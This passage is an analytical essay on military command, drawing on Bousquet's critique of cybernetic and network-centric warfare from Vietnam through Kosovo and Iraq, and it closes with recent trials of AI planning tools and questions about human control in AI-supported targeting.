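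Game theory was not the only reason for gradual bombing. Air & Space Forces Magazine stresses that officials also feared a confrontation with the Soviet Union or China, which could have led them to limit the raids without any theory of signalling. Many airmen concluded that the limits were the real mistake. Momyer, for example, thought that closing the North's ports and its railway to China might have broken its will to fight. The United States closed both in 1972, and the North's invasion that year failed to overrun the South. But by then the North was fighting large conventional battles that used up supplies quickly, so the result does not show that heavier bombing would have worked in 1965.

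### How much of the defeat does this explain?

In the abstract of his Cold War History article, Bousquet writes that the cybernetic approach "failed spectacularly the test of Vietnam". He is more careful in a footnote to his thesis, where he says that the defeat had many causes and cannot be reduced to how the military fought. The Vietcong persuaded the American public and politicians that the war could not be won, but did not beat the American forces in a conventional sense. Bousquet argues more narrowly that faith in technical methods led planners to overestimate what force alone could achieve and to neglect politics.

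The evidence supports some of this argument well. Truck claims and body counts both show that the reporting system exaggerated success, and the forecasts before the 1972 invasion show that commanders drew false conclusions from it. It is plausible that overload damaged decisions, but the evidence comes mainly from van Creveld and general descriptions of delay. It is much harder to show that cybernetic ideas caused the political failure, because a government could overestimate its military power or misjudge an enemy's determination without any computers.

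Statistics also exposed some of the failures. The Jasons reported in 1966 that the bombing had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support operations in the South, and McNamara told President Johnson much the same. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency were sceptical enough of pilots' truck claims to develop a formula that discounted them by 75 per cent, though the figure was arbitrary. Van Creveld concedes that a war without fronts would have been extremely difficult to follow without statistics. So the fault cannot simply be that officials counted things. McNamara took the evidence against the bombing seriously, and then looked for another technical system to replace it.

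A defender of the electronic battlefield could argue, with some justification, that its equipment was primitive and that better sensors and computers would cure its faults. The sensors tracked the attackers very effectively during the siege of Khe Sanh in 1968, when the Marines were defending a fixed base. Nalty thinks they might also work well in a desert. But Sturdevant judged that adequate coverage of the Laotian jungle would have needed far more sensors and better reconnaissance, which would have been prohibitively expensive and led to too many deaths.

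The Air Force also tried a new use for its sensors in 1972, when North Vietnamese artillery threatened the city of Hue. Microphones would pick up the sound of a gun firing, and a computer would work out the gun's position from the differences in when the sound reached three microphones. The project used more than 700 sensors and led to 204 air strikes, but the Air Force could not confirm that it had destroyed a single gun. Its engineers had warned beforehand that they had never tested the method amid the noise of battle.

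Bousquet replies to the defenders of better technology that the quality of information is inherently harder to measure than its quantity, and that subordinates tend to report what their superiors want to see. The first point is a little too strong, since engineers can test a sensor against traffic they already know about. The second applies to any equipment that depends on human reports. During the truck campaign, a special operations commander complained that the airmen who directed strikes were "telling commanders what they want to hear". Officers exaggerated enemy losses long before computers, so the problem comes partly from hierarchy. But in Vietnam, headquarters wanted far more of these figures, and its analysts could turn them into a result as precise as 11.7 per cent.

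## Network-centric warfare and military AI

The 1991 Gulf War suited centralized control far better than Vietnam had. Iraq's army, which had occupied Kuwait, met the American-led coalition in open desert, and its command system was as centralized as the American one but less capable. The historian Carter Malkasian (2021) reports that air attacks destroyed a fifth of Iraq's troops, tanks and armoured carriers before a ground campaign of only 100 hours. The coalition lost 240 soldiers, roughly one in 3,700, whereas armies in most earlier wars had lost between two and five in every hundred.

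Bousquet accepts the Gulf War as a success for centralized control. He thinks such control works in large, intense battles on uniform ground, but fails against a scattered enemy who blends into jungle or city. To explain why, he cites the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam, who argues that a hierarchy lets one commander make many units do the same thing on a large scale, but the units cannot coordinate in ways more complicated than the commander can grasp. A commander can grasp a tank advance across a desert, but not hundreds of separate fights in the streets of a city.

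Most American officers had never accepted that their methods failed in Vietnam. They blamed the politicians and went back to preparing for the Soviet army, and victory in the 1991 Gulf War seemed to prove them right. Rochlin and Demchak noted soon afterwards that promoters of high technology claimed the 100-hour war had vindicated them. Talk spread of a "revolution in military affairs", in which computers, networks and guided weapons would make war quick and predictable. The Gulf War revived this hope of prediction even though every published forecast had greatly overestimated the coalition's losses.

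Admiral William Owens, a leading advocate of this revolution, told the Senate in 2001 that American technology could watch a battlefield 250 miles on a side, day and night, and locate every vehicle to within about ten centimetres. A force that could see this much, he said, was "certain to prevail". He also questioned whether the services still needed so much duplication, which they had kept as insurance against the unexpected. Bousquet sees Owens's vision as a return to Westmoreland's automated battlefield of thirty years earlier. He also thinks Owens wanted to cut the duplication that lets a force survive a surprise.

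### Chaos, complexity and John Boyd

By then some officers had turned to a different science, chaos theory, which studies systems that follow fixed rules but in which tiny differences grow until nobody can forecast the outcome. If the error in a forecast doubles every hour, a staff that measures the starting position to one part in a thousand will have a useless forecast after about ten hours, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Sensors a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only ten hours.

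Complexity science studies how order can arise without anyone directing it, a process called self-organization. For example, an ant that finds food leaves a chemical trail, which other ants follow and strengthen until the colony settles on a short route. Scientists call this route "emergent" because it comes from the ants' interactions rather than a plan. The trail strengthens through positive feedback, in which a small change leads to further change in the same direction. A thermostat does the reverse by counteracting changes in temperature.

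Chaoplexic warfare, as Bousquet describes it, applies both sciences to armies. Commanders treat uncertainty as permanent, give units freedom to act on what they see locally, and connect units loosely enough that the rest can carry on when one fails. The Marine Corps manual of 1989 advised commanders to "impose a general framework of order on the disorder" rather than try to control each event. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, analysts who wrote for RAND, proposed swarming, in which small, dispersed units converge on an enemy from several directions, strike, and scatter again. Their historical examples include German U-boat packs, but Admiral Dönitz directed these by radio from his headquarters, so a force can swarm without decentralizing its command.

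Bousquet thinks jihadist networks and Iraqi insurgents put these ideas into practice better than the Pentagon did. Some of his evidence is thin. For example, he cites a statement by Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, that the pilots themselves decided which plane would hit which target. Mohammed said this as a prisoner of the Americans and may have had reasons to mislead them.

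Bousquet presents John Boyd, an Air Force colonel who began with the decisions of fighter pilots, as the American pioneer of chaoplexic warfare. In Boyd's OODA loop, a combatant observes the situation, orients himself by working out what it means, decides and acts. The loop resembles Wiener's feedback loop but differs in the orientation step. A thermostat can adjust the heating but cannot change what it measures, whereas Boyd wanted people to break up their own assumptions and build new ones, which he called "destruction and creation". In Laos, for example, staff who corrected their count of wrecked trucks were adjusting within a framework. They would have been reorienting if they had asked whether the trucks were using roads that nobody had found.

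Boyd wanted his side to go through the loop faster than the enemy, by which he meant adapting faster. He also advised varying the tempo, so that the enemy could never find a pattern and would fall back on ideas that no longer fitted the battle.

### One picture for every unit

Network-centric warfare brought some of this thinking into official doctrine. Arthur Cebrowski, a Navy vice-admiral, and John Garstka set it out in a 1998 article that borrowed from business as well as complexity theory. Cebrowski became head of the Pentagon's new Office of Force Transformation in 2001. By 2004 the Pentagon planned to spend at least $200 billion on the necessary networks over the next decade.

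Traditionally, the crew of each ship, aircraft or tank relied mainly on their own sensors and reported what they saw to others by voice. Cebrowski and Garstka wanted to connect every sensor, commander and weapon to one network, which would combine the reports into a common picture of the battle. The aim was information superiority, meaning that American forces would know more than the enemy, sooner and more accurately. The ideal was "100% relevant content, 100% accuracy, and zero time delay".

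Units that shared the picture would also share an understanding of the situation, and could then coordinate without detailed orders. The theorists called this self-synchronization. If defenders at a bridge held up one company, a second company could see this on its screen, cross the river elsewhere and attack the defenders from the side. It would need only the commander's general intent and the rules of engagement. Cebrowski argued that armies directed from above must stop after each engagement while headquarters arranges the next one, which gives the enemy time to recover, and that self-synchronized units would not need to stop.

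David Alberts and Richard Hayes, two other theorists of the doctrine, went further in 2003, writing that nobody can impose control on a system of many independent actors. Commanders can only set the starting conditions and influence how people behave, so that acceptable results emerge. In theory, this is almost the opposite of cybernetic warfare.

### Bousquet's objections

Bousquet doubts that practice would match the paper. One reason is that chaos limits what information superiority can achieve. Even a commander who knew the rules perfectly and measured the present almost perfectly could not predict far ahead, and in war nobody knows the rules or even all the variables. Bousquet concedes that short-term prediction may still be possible, so the objection does not defeat the idea. It counts more against Owens, who promised certain victory, than against Cebrowski, whose companies at the river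 need to know only what is happening now.

Knowing what is happening now is also difficult. Two units can look at the same column of vehicles on the same screen and disagree about whether it is attacking or retreating. Milan Vego, a naval theorist whom Bousquet quotes, argues that uncertainty comes less from gaps in information than from misunderstanding it. More reports can make this worse when they conflict. Better data links also do not solve the problem of enemy deception.

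The network can also strengthen the hierarchy it was supposed to loosen. During the war in Afghanistan, Predator drones sent live video to Central Command's headquarters in Florida and to the Pentagon. According to a Washington Post report that Bousquet cites, the video gave soldiers on the ground little useful information and encouraged senior staffs to micromanage the fighting. Headquarters can also decide how much of the common picture each unit sees.

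That is only one case, but theorists of the doctrine, including Alberts and Garstka, had acknowledged the underlying problem in 2001. They wrote that the best information might now be at senior headquarters rather than with the unit in the field. German commanders in the Second World War delegated decisions because the officer on the spot usually knew more than they did. If headquarters knows more, it loses its best reason to delegate. Bousquet expects doctrine and organization to matter more than technology, since commanders can use the same equipment for opposite purposes.

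Bousquet's point about ants is cleverer but proves less. Cebrowski claimed the authority of complexity theory, yet an ant acts on what it senses nearby, while his soldiers would depend on a picture of the whole battlefield. Someone would have to gather that information centrally before soldiers could make their own decisions. This shows that the doctrine misused the science, but not that the doctrine would fail, because soldiers, unlike ants, can read a map. They may even need one, since a colony finds its route by sending out huge numbers of ants, most of which go the wrong way, and no army could waste soldiers that way.

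Bousquet also accuses the doctrine's advocates of reducing Boyd's loop to speed. In 2003 General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that American forces would be able "to observe, decide, and act" faster than an adversary. He left out orientation, the step Boyd thought most important. Myers's wording alone is weak evidence, but Chuck Spinney, who worked closely with Boyd, found the same omission in the design of the systems. Their computers compared sensor data with templates of how the enemy should look. If the enemy behaved differently, the computers would produce the wrong answer however fast they were.

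### Needing less information

These objections rest on a choice that Bousquet takes from van Creveld. An army that lacks the information to carry out a task can increase its capacity to collect and process information, which leads to more channels and a larger headquarters, or it can reorganize so that it needs less. It can reduce its need through rigid drill, like Frederick the Great's, or by dividing the task among semi-autonomous units. Van Creveld ranked the semi-autonomous units first.

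Network-centric warfare combines a huge increase in information with semi-autonomous units. Bousquet thinks this gives up the main advantage of decentralizing, that units can keep fighting when they know very little. Troops who grow used to the network may lose the skill of working without it, and a competent enemy will attack the network.

Arquilla and Ronfeldt would disagree, because they held that the real gains come from pairing decentralization with "topsight", a view of the whole from above. The two are compatible, provided units still train to fight when their screens fail. Van Creveld's ranking also comes from wars fought before such networks existed, and Bousquet admitted in 2007 that it was too early to tell. By then he had the example of a recent air campaign in which better sensors had again misled the people using them.

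### Counting tanks in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Serbian forces for 78 days to drive them out of Kosovo. The Serbs used decoys and camouflage, and switched their radars on only briefly. Bousquet takes his figures from a 2000 Newsweek report, which revealed that Air Force investigators had found far fewer wrecks than NATO had claimed. In September 1999 General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, had presented figures much closer to the original claims.

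| Target | First claim | NATO, September 1999 | Wrecks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery pieces | 450 | 389 (with mortars) | 20 |

The investigators found about 12 per cent of the tanks first claimed, 8 per cent of the carriers and 4 per cent of the guns. The two later columns measure slightly different things, however. Clark's staff counted successful strikes, using evidence such as cockpit video, pilots' reports and inspections on the ground. A strike might only damage a tank, and the Serbs could have towed some wrecks away before anyone inspected them. The number of wrecks is therefore a minimum, and the number of strikes probably overstates how many tanks were destroyed.

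Bousquet does not mention the September assessment, which weakens his use of the figures. But the assessment does not show that the sensors were reliable. The estimates for tanks still differed by a factor of more than six after the war, when NATO's inspectors could walk over the ground, and commanders had much less information to act on during the bombing.

Bousquet goes too far when he calls the bombing plainly ineffective. Serbia did withdraw from Kosovo, and NATO had also bombed bridges, power stations and other targets in Serbia itself. The campaign tested the assumption that modern sensors can see through deliberate deception, which held up poorly. It did not test self-synchronization, because NATO ran the campaign from the top.

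### After Iraq

The rapid invasion of Iraq in 2003 looked at first like a triumph for network-centric warfare. When the occupation went wrong, the Pentagon soon dropped the term. For the second edition of his book, Bousquet examined what had replaced it. He told the Swedish Defence University that chaoplexity "still remains the only game in town". Counterinsurgency and counterterrorism had stressed networks and decentralization, and so did the newer plans for conflict with great powers. Western armed forces had pursued the idea for twenty or thirty years without gaining the promised benefits.

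His explanation is that armies belong to states, and states are hierarchical. An army that really became a horizontal network might no longer obey its government, so "a fully chaoplexic army might be something we don't really want to see." This is a persuasive argument that decentralization can only go so far. It also makes the theory hard to refute, because an advocate can always blame a failure on too little decentralization.

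In the interview with E-International Relations, Bousquet says that robotics and AI have become central to a new set of concepts that draw on chaoplexity. One is mosaic warfare, in which commanders would quickly assemble a force from many small, interchangeable units, some of them uncrewed. He says that crediting Ukraine's early successes against Russia to decentralized command, as some commentators did, is "likely an overly simplistic analysis" because conditions on the battlefield keep changing.

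Bousquet has since worked more directly on AI. With Matthew Ford he directs AI-WAR, a new research network on AI, autonomous systems and war, which scheduled its first Swedish Defence University *Open seminar* (2026) for 8 October. The second Swedish Defence University *Open seminar* (2026), planned for 13 November, was about drone operators in Ukraine. Its speakers, Olga Matveieva and Vasil Navumau, interviewed twelve operators and found that their work is mostly maintenance, repair and coordination, on a mixture of state, commercial and donated equipment that crews constantly have to adapt. Twelve interviews is a small sample, but they suggest that some of the improvisation outsiders admire comes from shortages rather than doctrine.

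### AI in the headquarters

Recent AI systems do staff work, turning reports into options for a commander. In September 2025 the U.S. Air Force compared such tools with human planners. Its *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes a simulated coalition battle, run at an unclassified Nellis Air Force Base centre in Las Vegas. One task was to protect a disabled, drifting Navy vessel, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

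In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) report that the best tool produced its plans in less than a minute and that 97 per cent were viable, meaning they could work with the available fuel and forces. The human planners took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options were viable. But the company behind the best tool had cleaned and standardized the data first, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes an earlier trial in which the machines offered thirty times as many options as people did but were no more accurate.

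Both results leave open who should make the decisions. A junior headquarters with such a tool could do planning that once needed a large staff, and so could act more independently. A senior headquarters could use the same tool to plan for every unit below it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* warns of this second outcome, in which micromanagement displaces mission command, the practice of giving subordinates an aim and letting them choose the method. It recommends moving between centralized and decentralized command as the mission requires.

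A commander may also keep the formal decision but lose much of the control. The Pentagon's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, scans intelligence and operational systems and offers commanders options within seconds, while people still select the targets. In doctoral research described in the Swedish Defence University's *How AI can improve military decision support* (2025), Peter Bovet Emanuel challenges the usual assumption that humans remain in control of AI-supported targeting. His doubt seems reasonable if the machine chooses which options the commander sees and there is little time to look for others.

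Richards and Arrington favour smaller headquarters, which can disperse and are harder for an enemy to detect. Unlike Owens, they want to keep some duplication, because a small staff may not cope if it loses its network or a senior officer during a crisis. They propose that the Pentagon use one headquarters as a test bed. This trial would be much more informative than the one in Las Vegas if the organizers also fed the staff false reports and cut its connections.
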